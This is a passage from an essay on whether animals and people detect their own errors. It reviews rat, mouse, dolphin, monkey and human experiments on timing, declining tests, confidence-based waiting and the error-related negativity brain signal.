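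Balcı, in *Tracing the shadow of time* (2022), a commentary on the rat experiment, describes two ways around the problem. In the retrospective account, the brain runs several clocks at once. A motor clock might determine when the rat releases the lever, while a sensory clock separately measures how long the lever was down. If the sensory clock reads 4.3 seconds when the motor clock reads 3.7, the difference is an imperfect sign that the rat was late. In the prospective account, some neurons register how fast the clock is running before the rat responds, and the rat compares that speed with the usual one. A clock running slower than usual will make the interval too long, so the rat could know about its error before completing it.

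According to Balcı, recordings in rats doing simpler reaction-time tasks give some support to both accounts. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to errors after the rats had made them, while activity in parts of the motor cortex differed between correct and incorrect responses before the rats made them. He suggests that a good model will need both kinds of computation. In a later talk, *“Catching yourself trip” on timing errors*, he presented a mathematical model of each account. The anticipatory model could also use the error signal to improve the timing as it happened.

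The retrospective account is awkward for Allen because a rat that compares two clocks is like the thermostat that compares two sensors. The target still determines when the motor clock triggers the response, but the rat can notice that the clocks disagree without consulting the target again. The prospective account does require a stored standard, the clock's usual speed. But this standard concerns the rat's own workings, so it is a stretch to say that it represents the rat's world.

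A rat might also tell the time by its own behaviour. If it always sniffs the left corner and then turns round while it waits, its position when it presses the lever again will indicate roughly how long it has waited, and it can perceive its position. *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration* describes three rats and a mouse that learned to report whether the gap between two tones was longer than 1.5 seconds. They could move about during the gap, and their behaviour predicted their reports. This may be why the press group did better than the hold group in the lever experiment, since a rat between two presses has more freedom to use a routine than one that must keep a paw on the lever. The press group's timing was also more variable, but Kononowicz and colleagues found that this did not account for its advantage, and they suspected that the different movements required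 of the two groups did.

### Two rules that predict the same choices

One critic of the rat experiment accepts the data but disputes that the rats were monitoring errors, because a rat could choose the right port without comparing its production with the target. The dispute is about the **decision variable**, the internal quantity that determines the choice. Let *t* be the rat's internal estimate of how long its production lasted, and *m* its memory of the target. If the rat monitors its error, it uses one of two comparisons:

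- it treats the production as long when *t*/*m* > *k* (the ratio rule), or
- it treats the production as long when *t* − *m* > *d* (the difference rule).

Here *k* and *d* are margins that the rat has learned. Alternatively, the rat may treat a production as long when *t* > *c*, where *c* is a duration it has learned because food has tended to come from one port after productions shorter than *c* and from the other after longer ones. In that case, the rat doesn't need to know what it was aiming for.

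As long as the target stays the same, the rules make identical predictions. If *m* is 3.2 seconds, the ratio rule with *k* = 1.25, the difference rule with *d* = 0.8 and a fixed threshold with *c* = 4.0 all put the border at 4.0 seconds. The rat's memory of the target may fluctuate from trial to trial, which would make the first two borders fluctuate, but a learned threshold could fluctuate just as much. More trials would not distinguish the rules, since every rat had a single target throughout the tests.

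Kononowicz and colleagues considered whether their rats had merely learned which rewards go with which durations. They argued that a rat that remembered two durations, one for each port, should produce intervals in two clusters, but their rats' intervals formed only one. This is a fair objection to the two-duration version of the idea, but it doesn't rule out a fixed-threshold rule, because a rat with a single learned threshold would not be expected to produce two clusters.

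The critic also proposed separating the rules by changing the target and seeing whether the rat's skill carries over. The rat would learn to time two intervals, then learn the rule about the ports with only one of them. The experimenter would then test the rat with the other.

Suppose the second target is 6.4 seconds, twice the first. A rat's productions should then be about twice as long. They should also be about twice as spread out, because animals' timing has the **scalar property**, meaning the spread of their productions grows in proportion to the interval they are timing. If the productions were 3.4, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6 seconds before, they might now be 6.8, 7.6, 8.4 and 9.2. The experimenter doubles the border too, from 4.0 to 8.0 seconds.

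| Production with the 6.4-second target | Correct answer | Ratio rule (*k* = 1.25) | Difference rule (*d* = 0.8 s) | Fixed threshold (*c* = 4.0 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 s | short | short | short | long |
| 7.6 s | short | short | long | long |
| 8.4 s | long | long | long | long |
| 9.2 s | long | long | long | long |

A rat that uses the ratio rule does as well as before without new training. A rat that uses the fixed threshold treats every production as long, because no rewarded production can now be shorter than 6.4 seconds. A rat that uses the difference rule performs between these two. The experimenter should analyze the short productions separately, since a rat that treats every production as long will get all the long ones right.

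Nobody appears to have published this test. Rodents could plausibly manage the first part of it. Aggadi, Krikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Rats and mice rapidly update timed behaviors*, studied how both species adjust to new intervals, but they did not ask the animals to judge their own errors. Other researchers have tested mice with several targets, but retrained them on each one, which would give the mice time to learn a new threshold.

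Even if a rat clearly passed the transfer test, some doubt would remain. In *Representation of interval timing by temporally scalable firing patterns*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of rats that had learned to estimate two intervals. Some neurons showed the same pattern of activity for both, stretched in proportion to the interval. Cooling the area slowed the rats' estimates, which suggests that the brain uses this activity to keep time. If a signal of this kind climbed to 100 at the target, whether the target was 3.2 or 6.4 seconds, it would reach a fixed threshold of 125 at 4.0 seconds in one case and 8.0 in the other. A rat that used this threshold to choose a port would pass the test without comparing anything with a remembered target. It would still need stored information about both targets to set the signal's speed, but it would use that information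 to produce the interval rather than to check it.

A failure would also be ambiguous. Even a rat that could compare its production with the target might have found it easier, over dozens of sessions, to learn that the reward is on the left after any production longer than four seconds.

A learned threshold is an internal standard in the broad sense, because the rat stores a value of about four seconds and checks its production against it when nothing it perceives lasts four seconds. Both explanations therefore support the weakest of the three conclusions one might draw from error detection, that the animal stores a reference value. They differ over how the rat uses that value. A rat that remembers the target can register that it missed, whereas a rat with only the threshold sorts its productions as it might sort high tones to the left and low tones to the right, and neither kind of production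 counts as a mistake.

Both kinds of production earned food in this experiment, which makes it harder to say that the rats detected errors. Productions shorter than 3.2 seconds were plain failures, but they ended the trial before the rat could judge them. Balcı notes that the experiment did not test whether rats know the direction of their errors, and he thinks future animal research should.

### People who say whether they were early or late

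People can report the direction of their timing errors. In 2017 Balcı and Başak Akdoğan asked participants to reproduce an interval, then judge how close they had come and whether their attempt was too short or too long. The judgements followed both the size and the direction of the errors. The usual analysis combined a confidence rating with a separate answer of "shorter" or "longer". *Temporal error monitoring with directional error magnitude judgements* (2020) replaced these with a single judgement of both size and direction, and described the ability as robust.

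In *Temporal Metacognition as the Decoding of Self-Generated Brain Dynamics* (Kononowicz, Roger and van Wassenhove, 2019), 12 people pressed a button, waited until they thought 1.45 seconds had passed, and pressed it again. They then marked on a scale how much too short or too long they thought the interval had been. Feedback came only after this rating, on every trial in two of the six blocks and on 15 per cent of trials in the other four. The ratings followed the actual intervals closely from trial to trial, though people found small errors harder to judge than large ones.

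The researchers worried that people might be deliberately making some intervals long or short so that they would be easy to rate. In a control experiment, they gave points for accurate timing in one block and for accurate ratings in another. The relation between intervals and ratings was much the same in both blocks, so participants probably weren't making intervals easy to rate on purpose.

When feedback became rare, people's intervals grew by about 90 milliseconds on average. The researchers could not tell whether the lack of feedback caused this or whether people slowed down as the session went on. To keep this drift out of their main analysis, they compared each interval and rating with the average for its block. The result therefore shows that people know when an interval is long by their current standards, but not that they know when those standards have drifted away from 1.45 seconds.

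We would expect this if people check their performance against a stored target that can itself be wrong. Someone whose target has drifted from 1.45 to 1.54 seconds will notice her error when she produces 1.7 seconds, but 1.54 will seem perfect to her. The drift alone does not show that the standard is a memory of the target, because an internal clock that gradually slowed down would have the same effect.

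People might also judge their interval by perceiving it. They feel two taps, and they could judge the gap between them as they would judge the gap between a stranger's taps. They would still need to remember the target, but they would have no special access to their own errors. *Psychophysical dissection of temporal error monitoring* compares people's judgements of their own errors with their judgements of other people's. Their confidence depended mainly on the absolute distance from the target, and this dependence was stronger for their own errors. Earlier work also found that people track the size of their own errors better than the size of other people's. So they may have some information about their own timing that the taps do not supply, such as a sense of how the interval was going before they ended it.

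Judgements of direction, by contrast, depended more on the relative distance from the target. If you are 0.2 seconds late on both a one-second and a two-second target, the absolute errors are equal, but the relative error on the two-second target is half as large. The ratio and difference rules may therefore both be right about people, for different judgements. This makes it less certain that a rat comparing its productions with the target would pass the transfer test as neatly as the ratio rule predicts.

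Asking people about their errors may also encourage them to monitor errors they would otherwise have ignored. Balcı and Yallak (2022), in *Metric error monitoring for a cleaner record of timing*, raised this concern about the earlier experiments, in which researchers questioned participants explicitly. A person who expects a question can prepare for it by attending to her timing, and so can a rat after 36 sessions of training with the ports.

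### Mice waiting for a reward

Experiments with mice have measured how eagerly the animals expect food, rather than having them choose a port. Minary (2023), in *Mice Can Monitor Their Timing Errors*, trained 16 mice to hold a lever down for a minimum time. On test trials there was a delay after they let go, and she counted how often they poked their noses into the food hopper. They poked more after holding the lever for about the right time than after letting go too soon.

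A mouse could do this without knowing how long it had held the lever. Öztel and Balcı (2024), in *Mice monitor their timing errors*, point out that in such tasks animals sometimes let go on impulse and sometimes wait deliberately. A mouse might only be able to tell which of the two it had done. Consistent with this, they report that in Minary's experiment the poking did not vary with distance from the target once impulsive responses were excluded. A sense of having acted hastily would be a confidence signal rather than a comparison with a target.

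Öztel and Balcı therefore designed a stricter task for seven mice, with targets of 550, 750 and then 1,100 milliseconds. The mice were always rewarded for productions that hit the target, and the chance of a reward fell steadily the further a production overshot it. On test trials the mice waited 2 to 11 seconds to find out whether they would be rewarded. They poked most often after productions near the middle of their range and less often after shorter or longer ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that the mice monitored errors in both directions.

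This evidence is weaker than it sounds and needs to be replicated, because it comes from seven mice and depends on how a few very long productions are treated. When the experimenters discarded extreme productions by the rule normally used for human participants, the pattern was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.079). It remained significant (p = 0.003) under a more lenient rule, which they consider better suited to mice.

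Both sides of the curve also have possible explanations that do not involve error detection. According to the description of the procedure, a production shorter than the target ended the trial at once, and the lever withdrew and the hopper stayed dark. A mouse that poked less after a short production may have been responding to the dark hopper, which is external feedback. Long productions were not followed by this cue, but they had been rewarded less often in training, and a mouse could have learned how much food to expect after each duration. This is the fixed-threshold explanation again, with a gradual decline instead of a single border. The researchers accept that the mice may have learned the reward schedule, but argue that a mouse must know what it has produced to apply it. They are right, but this shows only that the mouse keeps track of its production, not that it compares the production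 with a target.

### Brain recordings and silenced brain areas

If the brain judged timing only after the response, its activity during the interval should be unrelated to the judgement. Kononowicz, Roger and van Wassenhove recorded the electrical and magnetic activity of participants' brains, concentrating on beta oscillations, rhythmic activity at roughly 15 to 40 cycles a second. The strength of these oscillations was related both to the length of the interval people produced and to how they rated it afterwards. The researchers suggest that it reflects a network state that helps determine the interval, and that people judge their timing by reading out this state. This would favour the prospective account, but the correlation does not establish that the brain uses this state to judge its timing.

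Sena Nur Bilgin's thesis *When the Brain Times Itself* approaches the same question through people's movements. A more variable movement should help people judge their timing if they do so by noticing a mismatch between the movement they intended and the one they made, but should make their judgements worse if they rely on an internal clock. Bilgin compared pressing a button with moving a joystick. The joystick made people worse at judging their errors but no worse at timing, which she takes as evidence that they rely on the clock. But a more demanding movement might have distracted them from the judgement, whatever they based it on.

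Bilgin also tested rats and people with the same trial structure and rules. Both could judge their errors on individual trials. The rats relied more on the trial they had just completed, while the people relied more on the history of earlier trials and on what they had learned about the rewards. A person's success in such a task can therefore depend more on general knowledge of how the task works than a rat's does, so better performance by people need not reflect a better internal standard. When Bilgin equated the two species' grasp of the rules, the difference in performance shrank.

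In a third study, Bilgin trained a neural network to decode people's timing from single-trial recordings of their brain activity. The network could predict how accurate an interval was from any one of three frequency bands. It required all three to predict whether the person's own evaluation would be correct, but could make this prediction while the interval was still in progress. Bilgin concludes that evaluating an interval is a different process from producing one. However, the signals a decoder requires are only indirect evidence of what the brain uses, and a more complicated pattern could reflect the same process measured with more noise.

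An intervention in rats gives more direct support for the separation. In *Differential Contributions of Anterior Cingulate and Orbito-Frontal Cortex to action timing*, a preprint, researchers used drugs to silence one of two frontal areas while rats produced intervals and reported their errors. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made the rats worse at producing the intervals, and larger doses had larger effects. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex did not impair their timing, but they overestimated their errors and were more often overconfident when they were wrong.

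If rats reported their errors by passing on the reading that had triggered their response, they should not show this second result, since their responses were as good as ever. The judgement must also depend on something else that the drug disturbed. The researchers found that the rats made less use of earlier trials and that their thresholds for choosing a port had shifted. But a shifted threshold could equally reflect a border learned from food or a margin around a remembered target, because in both cases the rat needs one value for ending the interval and another for choosing a port.

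## Experiments in which animals decline a test or wait on a choice

The rats that timed a lever press judged something they had already done. In many other experiments, an animal can decline a difficult test before answering. A student who skips an exam question because she expects to get it wrong knows only that an error is likely. To meet Allen's second condition, she would have to answer and then realise that her answer was wrong.

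Declining a question is weaker evidence of an internal standard than noticing an error after answering. A student can skip a question about the capital of Mongolia because nothing comes to mind, even if she never learned the answer. To realise that she wrote down the wrong city, she would normally need to remember the right one, or at least something that rules out the one she wrote. An animal that declines a test may therefore be responding only to a weak perception or memory. An animal that answers first and then bets on its answer provides better evidence, though it may still know only how likely it was to be right.

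### A dolphin with a third option

J. David Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin*, trained a dolphin to give one response to a tone of 2,100 Hz and another to any lower tone. The dolphin could also make a third response, which the researchers called "uncertain", to escape the trial and move on to an easier one. It did this most often for tones just below 2,100 Hz, which it was most likely to misclassify. On these trials it also hesitated and wavered between the responses. People doing a similar task used the third response in much the same way.

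The dolphin may have noticed that it was unsure, but it may also have simply sorted the tones into three groups. The "low" response to a very low tone earned a reward nearly every time. When a tone was slightly below the standard, either main response often earned nothing, while the third response led to a trial the dolphin could win. The dolphin could have learned to give the third response to a narrow band of tones, just as it had learned to give the "low" response to the tones below that band. It could then choose based on the tone alone, without any information about its own state.

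Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, describe the same problem in an early experiment where monkeys classified boxes of pixels as dense or sparse and could opt out of a trial. The box was still on the screen when the monkeys decided, so they could have relied on how often boxes of that density had earned them food.

### Declining a memory test before it appears

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, removed the stimulus before the animal decided whether to take a test. Each of two monkeys studied an image on a touchscreen and, after a delay, could either take a memory test or decline it. On a third of the trials, the monkey could not decline. The test was to pick out the studied image from among several. A correct answer earned a preferred food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less preferred food. The test images appeared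 only after the monkey had chosen, so it could see neither the studied image nor the alternatives while deciding.

Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they were forced to take, as we would expect if they declined tests when they had forgotten the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey remembers the image on 60 per cent of trials and picks it on 95 per cent of those, and guesses among four images on the rest. On forced tests it will score 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 25 = 67 per cent. On chosen tests it will score 95 per cent if it declines whenever it has forgotten, but still 67 per cent if it declines at random.

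A monkey could use the length of the delay as an external cue, learning to decline tests after long delays without consulting its memory. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, reproduces the results of one monkey that declined more tests after longer delays. But the monkey was also more accurate on tests it chose to take than on forced tests after the same delay, especially when the delay was long. Delay alone could not produce this difference, so the monkey must have been using something that varied between trials with equal delays.

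Differences in attention could explain why the monkeys declined some tests. A monkey that was drowsy when the image appeared would remember it poorly, and if it was still drowsy after the delay, it might prefer the easy option. Hampton therefore left out the image on some trials, and both monkeys declined more of these tests. They had no image to remember on these trials, however alert they were, so changes in alertness do not explain this result. The monkeys might have declined because the missing image made the trial seem odd, but that would not explain why they were more accurate on the ordinary tests they chose to take.

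Hampton's design therefore comes closer to what Allen needs than the dolphin experiment does, because the monkey's choice depended on something it had stored and could not currently see. But the choice may have depended only on whether a memory was present, not on its content. A monkey would touch the same symbol to take the test whether it remembered a picture of a parrot or a shoe. It also made this choice before giving any response that could be wrong.

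### When declining is always slightly attractive

Crystal was at first impressed enough by Hampton's experiment to adapt it for rats. In 2007, he and Foote played rats a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds, and the rats had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. Before the levers appeared, a rat could poke its nose into one hole to take the test or into another to decline it. A correct answer earned six food pellets, declining earned three, and a wrong answer earned none. The rats declined more often when the duration was close to the middle of the range. As durations approached the middle, their accuracy also fell more steeply when they were forced to take the test than when they had chosen to.

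Crystal came to doubt his own interpretation after Smith and three colleagues published a simple model in 2008 that could produce both results. In this model, each response has a strength, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest. For the rats, the strength of "short" falls exponentially as the noise seems longer, and the strength of "long" falls exponentially as the noise seems shorter. Declining has the same modest strength for every noise because it has always earned food.

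Suppose that when a noise seems to last 2 seconds, the response "short" has a strength of 100 and "long" has a strength of 10. In the middle of the range, both might have a strength of about 32. If declining always has a strength of 40, the rat will press a lever at the extremes and decline in the middle. Its impression of a given noise also varies from trial to trial. When it can decline, it answers only if the noise seems clearly short or clearly long, and it is then usually right. On forced tests it must also answer when the noise seems intermediate, and then it does little better than guess. This produces the gap in accuracy without any process that assesses whether the rat knows the answer.

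The rewards in Foote and Crystal's experiment make this explanation more plausible. A rat that guessed would earn three pellets per test on average, the same as it earned by declining, so declining could raise its average earnings only if it would otherwise score below chance. The rats declined anyway, so they seem to have found a guaranteed reward attractive in itself, as the model assumes.

Smith and colleagues had already tried to remove this attraction in a 2006 experiment that Englund and Beran describe. Monkeys classified boxes as dense or sparse in blocks of trials and got feedback only at the end of each block, in a different order from their answers. For example, a monkey that was right on the first and fourth trials, wrong on the second and opted out of the third received two pellets, then a timeout for the error, and nothing for opting out. The monkeys could hardly learn what each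 response to each density had earned. They still opted out, sometimes on densities they were good at classifying, while attempting others they were bad at. Englund and Beran argue that this could not happen if the monkeys were relying on the reward history of each density.

This is a good argument against the idea that monkeys learned which densities to avoid, but Crystal maintains that the 2008 model can also explain these results. The model does not require the monkey to link opting out with any particular density. A monkey that dislikes timeouts might have a mild tendency to opt out on every trial, and do so whenever that tendency was stronger than both its tendency to answer "dense" and its tendency to answer "sparse".

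The same reply weakens the evidence from transfer to new tasks. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness across multiple generalization tests* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) reports that monkeys went on declining selectively when the tests changed. A monkey that had only learned to decline for certain pictures could not have done so. But if the tendency to decline has a constant strength, the monkey will also decline in the new task whenever it has no strong tendency to give another answer. How well the skill transfers is also uncertain. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) describes monkeys as generalising "at least weakly" to other kinds of test.

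Smith has other evidence that declining is more than a trained habit. A second task that took up monkeys' attention impaired their use of the uncertain response more than their classification. A constant attraction to one option should need little attention. Capuchin monkeys are also much less likely than rhesus monkeys to decline difficult tests, and the evidence for pigeons is weak, although capuchins and pigeons both learn well from rewards. Crystal is not persuaded by the comparison between species, since an animal may fail a test because the experiment does not suit it. He cites later work in which capuchins changed how often they used the uncertain response depending on the risk.

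The two sides also disagree about what a simple model has to do. Crystal accepts that the existing models have flaws but thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on them. He thinks the models are useful because they show that the usual signs of self-monitoring can arise without it. He points out that a separate model by Mike Le Pelley, which uses only basic principles of associative learning, can reproduce the results of both Hampton's monkeys and Crystal's rats, and that other researchers have designed models specifically for timing tasks. He wants supporters of self-monitoring to produce an equally explicit model, so that researchers can find an experiment for which the two kinds of model predict different results. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the behaviour, but concludes that none of the standard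 tests entirely rules out other explanations.

Crystal is right that a consensus does not answer his objection. But a model that can fit a result after the fact is weaker evidence than one that predicted it, and the 2008 model would need additional assumptions to explain the effect of the second task on monkeys.

### Competing responses and hesitation

A dolphin that wavers between two paddles could use its wavering as a cue, and would then need to know only that it was drawn to both. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* points out that even people's reports of confidence depend partly on behaviour of this kind. The cue is not entirely private, because an observer can see the same movements that the animal feels.

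Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw the test images, so they could not have declined because they were torn between those images. Brown, Basile and colleagues, in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, tested how much difference it makes to see the images before choosing. Eight monkeys studied an image and later had to pick it out from four. In some sessions, the four images appeared only after the monkeys had chosen whether to take the test. In others, the images were already on the screen when they chose, but did not respond to touch. A correct answer earned two pellets and declining earned one, which was more than the half pellet that guessing would earn on average.

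The monkeys did better on chosen tests than on forced ones in both conditions, but the advantage was larger when they could see the images. Competition between the images cannot explain the whole effect, because the monkeys had an advantage even when they chose before seeing the images, but it may explain why the advantage grew. Brown and colleagues prefer to explain the increase by familiarity, the sense of having seen one of the images recently. They also found that monkeys took longer to choose with the images in view, which they attribute to the use of two signals instead of one, though competition between the images would also slow the choice.

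The researchers found a similar pattern when the monkeys could look at the sample again instead of declining the test. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) reports an experiment in which six monkeys did one task that favoured active memory and another that favoured familiarity. The monkeys judged their own memory accurately in both tasks, both during the delay and with the test in view. They were most accurate in the familiarity task with the test in view, as we would expect if seeing an image again makes its familiarity available. Their accuracy during the delay in that task is harder to explain, because the images meant to trigger a feeling of familiarity had not yet appeared. The monkeys may have been holding some images in mind anyway, or had some sense of how well they had taken in the sample.

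### Reading the strength of a memory

Crystal and Foote proposed in 2009 that Hampton's monkeys were responding directly to the strength of a fading memory trace. As the trace decays, taking the test becomes less attractive, while the appeal of declining stays the same. The monkey declines when taking the test becomes the less attractive option. This also explains the trials with no sample, because an image the monkey never saw leaves no trace. The result that excluded drowsiness therefore does not exclude this explanation.

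Hampton could accept most of this. He claims that monkeys can respond to the presence or absence of a memory, and he describes the cue they use as private, meaning that the monkey can detect it but an outside observer cannot. Crystal regards a response to a weak trace as an alternative to self-monitoring, whereas Hampton might well regard it as a basic form of self-monitoring. An experiment could show which signal the monkeys use, but it could not settle which uses of that signal count as self-monitoring.

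The strength of a single memory trace would not be enough to guide the choice to decline in some tests. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes experiments in which monkeys had to remember which of several events came first, and could decline to answer. A monkey may remember two pictures well and still not know their order. Hampton reports that monkeys do monitor this kind of memory. They might do this by comparing two traces, since the older one will usually be weaker and a small difference will make the order hard to judge. This is more complicated than reading one trace, but it still doesn't require the monkey to have the right answer and compare its own answer to it.

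In an experiment that Hampton describes, monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images than about low-contrast ones, although contrast made no difference to their accuracy. A monkey that checked its answer against a stored copy of the right one should not be more confident just because the image has high contrast. High-contrast images are often easier to see, and the monkeys seem to have relied on contrast as a cue even though it did not predict their accuracy in this experiment.

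These explanations matter differently to Allen than to Hampton or Crystal, because Allen needs an internal standard that represents the world. A memory trace does represent a particular image the monkey saw. The memory test is better evidence of this than the choice to decline it, because the monkey must use the content of its memory to pick the right image. But the monkey is looking at the image when it picks it, and may just choose the one that looks most familiar. Neither the test nor the choice to decline it shows that a monkey has found an error by comparing its response with what it remembers.

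### Rats that wait for water

An experiment in which the animal answers every time and then reveals its confidence avoids some of these problems. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) gave rats a mixture of two odours and trained them to go to one port if the first was stronger and to another if the second was. Water arrived after an unpredictable delay of half a second to 8 seconds if the choice was correct, and nothing happened if it was wrong. The rat could wait at the port or leave and start another trial. The researchers also withheld the water after 10 to 15 per cent of correct choices to measure how long rats would wait when they had been right.

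In an earlier version of this task, used in 2008, Adam Kepecs's laboratory recorded only whether the rat stayed or started again, and found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose activity tracked the rat's confidence. The waiting time in the later version gives a graded measure of confidence on the same trial as the choice. Lak and colleagues consider this an important advantage over tests that an animal can decline, because researchers cannot tell what an animal that declines would have answered, and it may decline only because its attention or motivation has lapsed.

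All ten rats waited longer when they were more likely to have been right, even when the researchers compared trials of similar difficulty. When the mixture was easy, they waited longer after a correct choice but less after a wrong one. The shorter waits after wrong choices on easy mixtures can arise from the rat's **distance from the category boundary**, the difference between how the odour seemed and an even mixture, so they don't establish that the rats recognised their errors, even the obvious ones.

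Let *x* be the rat's impression of the percentage of the first odour, *b* the boundary at 50 per cent, and *σ* the typical size of the noise in its impressions. The probability that its choice is right is then

*C* = Φ(|*x* − *b*| / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *σ* is 10 and a mixture seems to contain 60 per cent of the first odour, the rat's choice has about an 84 per cent chance of being right. If it seems to contain 52 per cent, the chance is about 58 per cent.

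Suppose the mixture really contains 80 per cent. A rat will go to the wrong port only if noise pushes its impression below 50, and the impression will then usually land just below 50, perhaps at 48. The rat will have little confidence in its choice and will soon leave. If the mixture contains 56 per cent, much less noise can cause an error, and the impression can more easily fall well below 50. The rat will then be more confident in its wrong choice and wait longer. It therefore gives up fastest on the errors that look most obvious to the experimenter, even though it doesn't notice that any of them is an error.

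In this model, *C* is never less than one half at the moment of choice, because a rat always goes to the port that its impression favours. It therefore never thinks that it has probably chosen the wrong one. The task falls short of error detection because the rat relies on the same impression that caused the mistake, which Allen argued could not give it any reason to revise its judgement. The rat can still use that impression to bet less when the evidence is weak. Like a timing rat with a learned threshold, it has a stored boundary, but it uses the boundary to make the choice and need not consult it again.

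The rat may become convinced that it was wrong while it waits. Each second without water makes it less likely that any is coming. Lak and colleagues calculate that the rat should leave after a time

*t* = *τ* ln[(*C* / (1 − *C*)) × ((1 − *κτ*) / *κτ*)],

where *τ* reflects how quickly water normally arrives, 1.5 seconds in their task, and *κ* is the rate at which the rat could earn rewards by starting again. If *κτ* is 0.1, a rat with a confidence of 50 per cent should wait about 3.3 seconds, and one with a confidence of 90 per cent about 6.6 seconds. Either rat should leave when the chance that it was right has fallen to 10 per cent. By then it behaves as though it has made an error, but what changed its mind was the missing water, which is external feedback. Only the difference between the two waiting times depends on what it knew when it arrived.

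Lak and colleagues used each rat's choices to estimate the amount of noise, then used its waiting times to fit a penalty for waiting. The resulting model closely predicted how waiting varied with difficulty and accuracy. The model's calculation is therefore enough to explain the rats' behaviour, though this doesn't prove that they performed it. Hesitation is a less likely explanation here, because the rats spent about the same time sniffing easy and difficult mixtures. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence and learning under uncertainty* describes another rat experiment in which waiting time was also a much better guide to confidence than reaction time.

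The researchers then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex with a drug in four rats. The rats chose ports as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but their waiting times were less closely related to whether they had been right, because they left sooner than before after correct choices and stayed longer after errors. A general loss of patience would have shortened both waits. In three other rats, the drug missed the area and had no effect on choices or waiting.

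This shows that waiting depends on something the choice does not need, but it does not show that the brain judges the odour a second time. Lak and colleagues think it likely that the brain computes choice and confidence together and passes the confidence on to the orbitofrontal cortex. Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could sometimes take a smaller, certain reward instead. The researchers recorded parietal neurons whose activity builds up with the evidence for a choice, and Lak and colleagues report that these neurons also encode confidence in it. The orbitofrontal cortex does not seem to be a general centre for judging one's own performance, since silencing a different area, the anterior cingulate cortex, distorted rats' judgements of their errors in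 the timing preprint described earlier.

Chimpanzees have done something similar to the rats, by walking to collect food. Englund and Beran describe an experiment in which chimpanzees answered questions on a computer, such as which symbol went with a photograph, but had to collect any food from a dispenser elsewhere. If they weren't there when it arrived, they lost it. The computer delayed its feedback, so a chimpanzee had to decide whether to set off before it knew if it had been right. The chimpanzees set off early more often when they had answered correctly. To match symbols with photographs, a chimpanzee must have learned which ones go together, and it could in principle check its answer against that knowledge. But it could also set off whenever the right symbol had come to mind quickly and strongly, and stay put when none had.

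An experimenter could test error detection more directly by letting the animal change its answer. Suppose a rat that has just arrived at one port could switch to the other before any water was due. In the simple model, the rat should never switch, because its confidence in its choice is always at least one half. If rats did switch, and mostly from wrong ports to right ones, they would have to be using information that the original choice left out. That information might be a stored standard, or it might come from the odour, which their brains had not finished processing when they set off.

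## Human errors noticed before any feedback

When people can change a wrong answer, they often do, and very quickly. Rabbitt (1966) gave people tasks with an unbroken series of signals, each requiring one of four responses, or one of ten in two other versions. Both their mistakes and their corrections were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses. The first correct response after a correction was slower than usual.

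Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, explain that people in such experiments correct most of their errors without any signal that they have made one. These corrections are faster than even their quickest ordinary responses, which come when the same signal appears twice in a row, so they are unlikely to be reactions to anything on the display. In the ten-choice tasks, a vague feeling that something was wrong would not have been enough to identify the correct response, because nine other responses remained.

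In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues cite, correct responses took 382 milliseconds on average and errors took 314, but corrections came only 179 milliseconds after errors. A thumb muscle starts to contract at least 70 milliseconds before the key registers the press, so these corrections began about 110 milliseconds after the error. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) cites corrections that came within 20 milliseconds, so those movements must have started before the person finished making the mistake.

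A person may therefore be able to correct an error without detecting it. If the brain sends out a hasty response and then a better-informed one, the second will look like a correction even if nothing in the brain registered that the first was wrong. Some of Rabbitt's later results are consistent with this. When he asked young adults to press a special key after any error, they signalled 79 per cent of their errors and took about 700 milliseconds, whereas corrections took about 250. People also often correct their errors when the experimenter has told them not to. A fast correction is therefore weaker evidence for Allen's second condition than it first appears, and it would help to know whether anything in the brain responds to the error itself.

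### A brain wave after wrong responses

In the early 1990s, research groups led by Michael Falkenstein and William Gehring found a brain signal that accompanies errors. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The signal, called the **error-related negativity** (ERN), is a brief negative shift in voltage near the midline at the front of the head. It begins around the time of a wrong response and peaks within about a tenth of a second.

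In *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025) measured it in 30 people. On each trial, participants saw a letter surrounded by eight irrelevant ones and had 600 milliseconds to press one key if the central letter was R or N and another if it was V or K. After practice, participants got feedback when they missed the deadline but not when they pressed the wrong key, which they did on about 10 per cent of trials. The researchers lined up the recordings by the moment of the keypress and averaged them separately for correct and wrong responses. Averaging tends to cancel out unrelated brain activity, leaving whatever regularly accompanies the keypress.

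The ERN does not depend on sensing the movement. Vidal and colleagues describe a woman who had lost the nerve fibres that carry touch and the sense of position but still had a large ERN when she made errors. In people with normal sensation, the ERN starts about 35 milliseconds after the muscle becomes active, before the key registers anything. The muscle activity is weaker on errors than on correct responses. This difference appears about 30 milliseconds after the activity starts, as if the brain were already trying to stop the movement.

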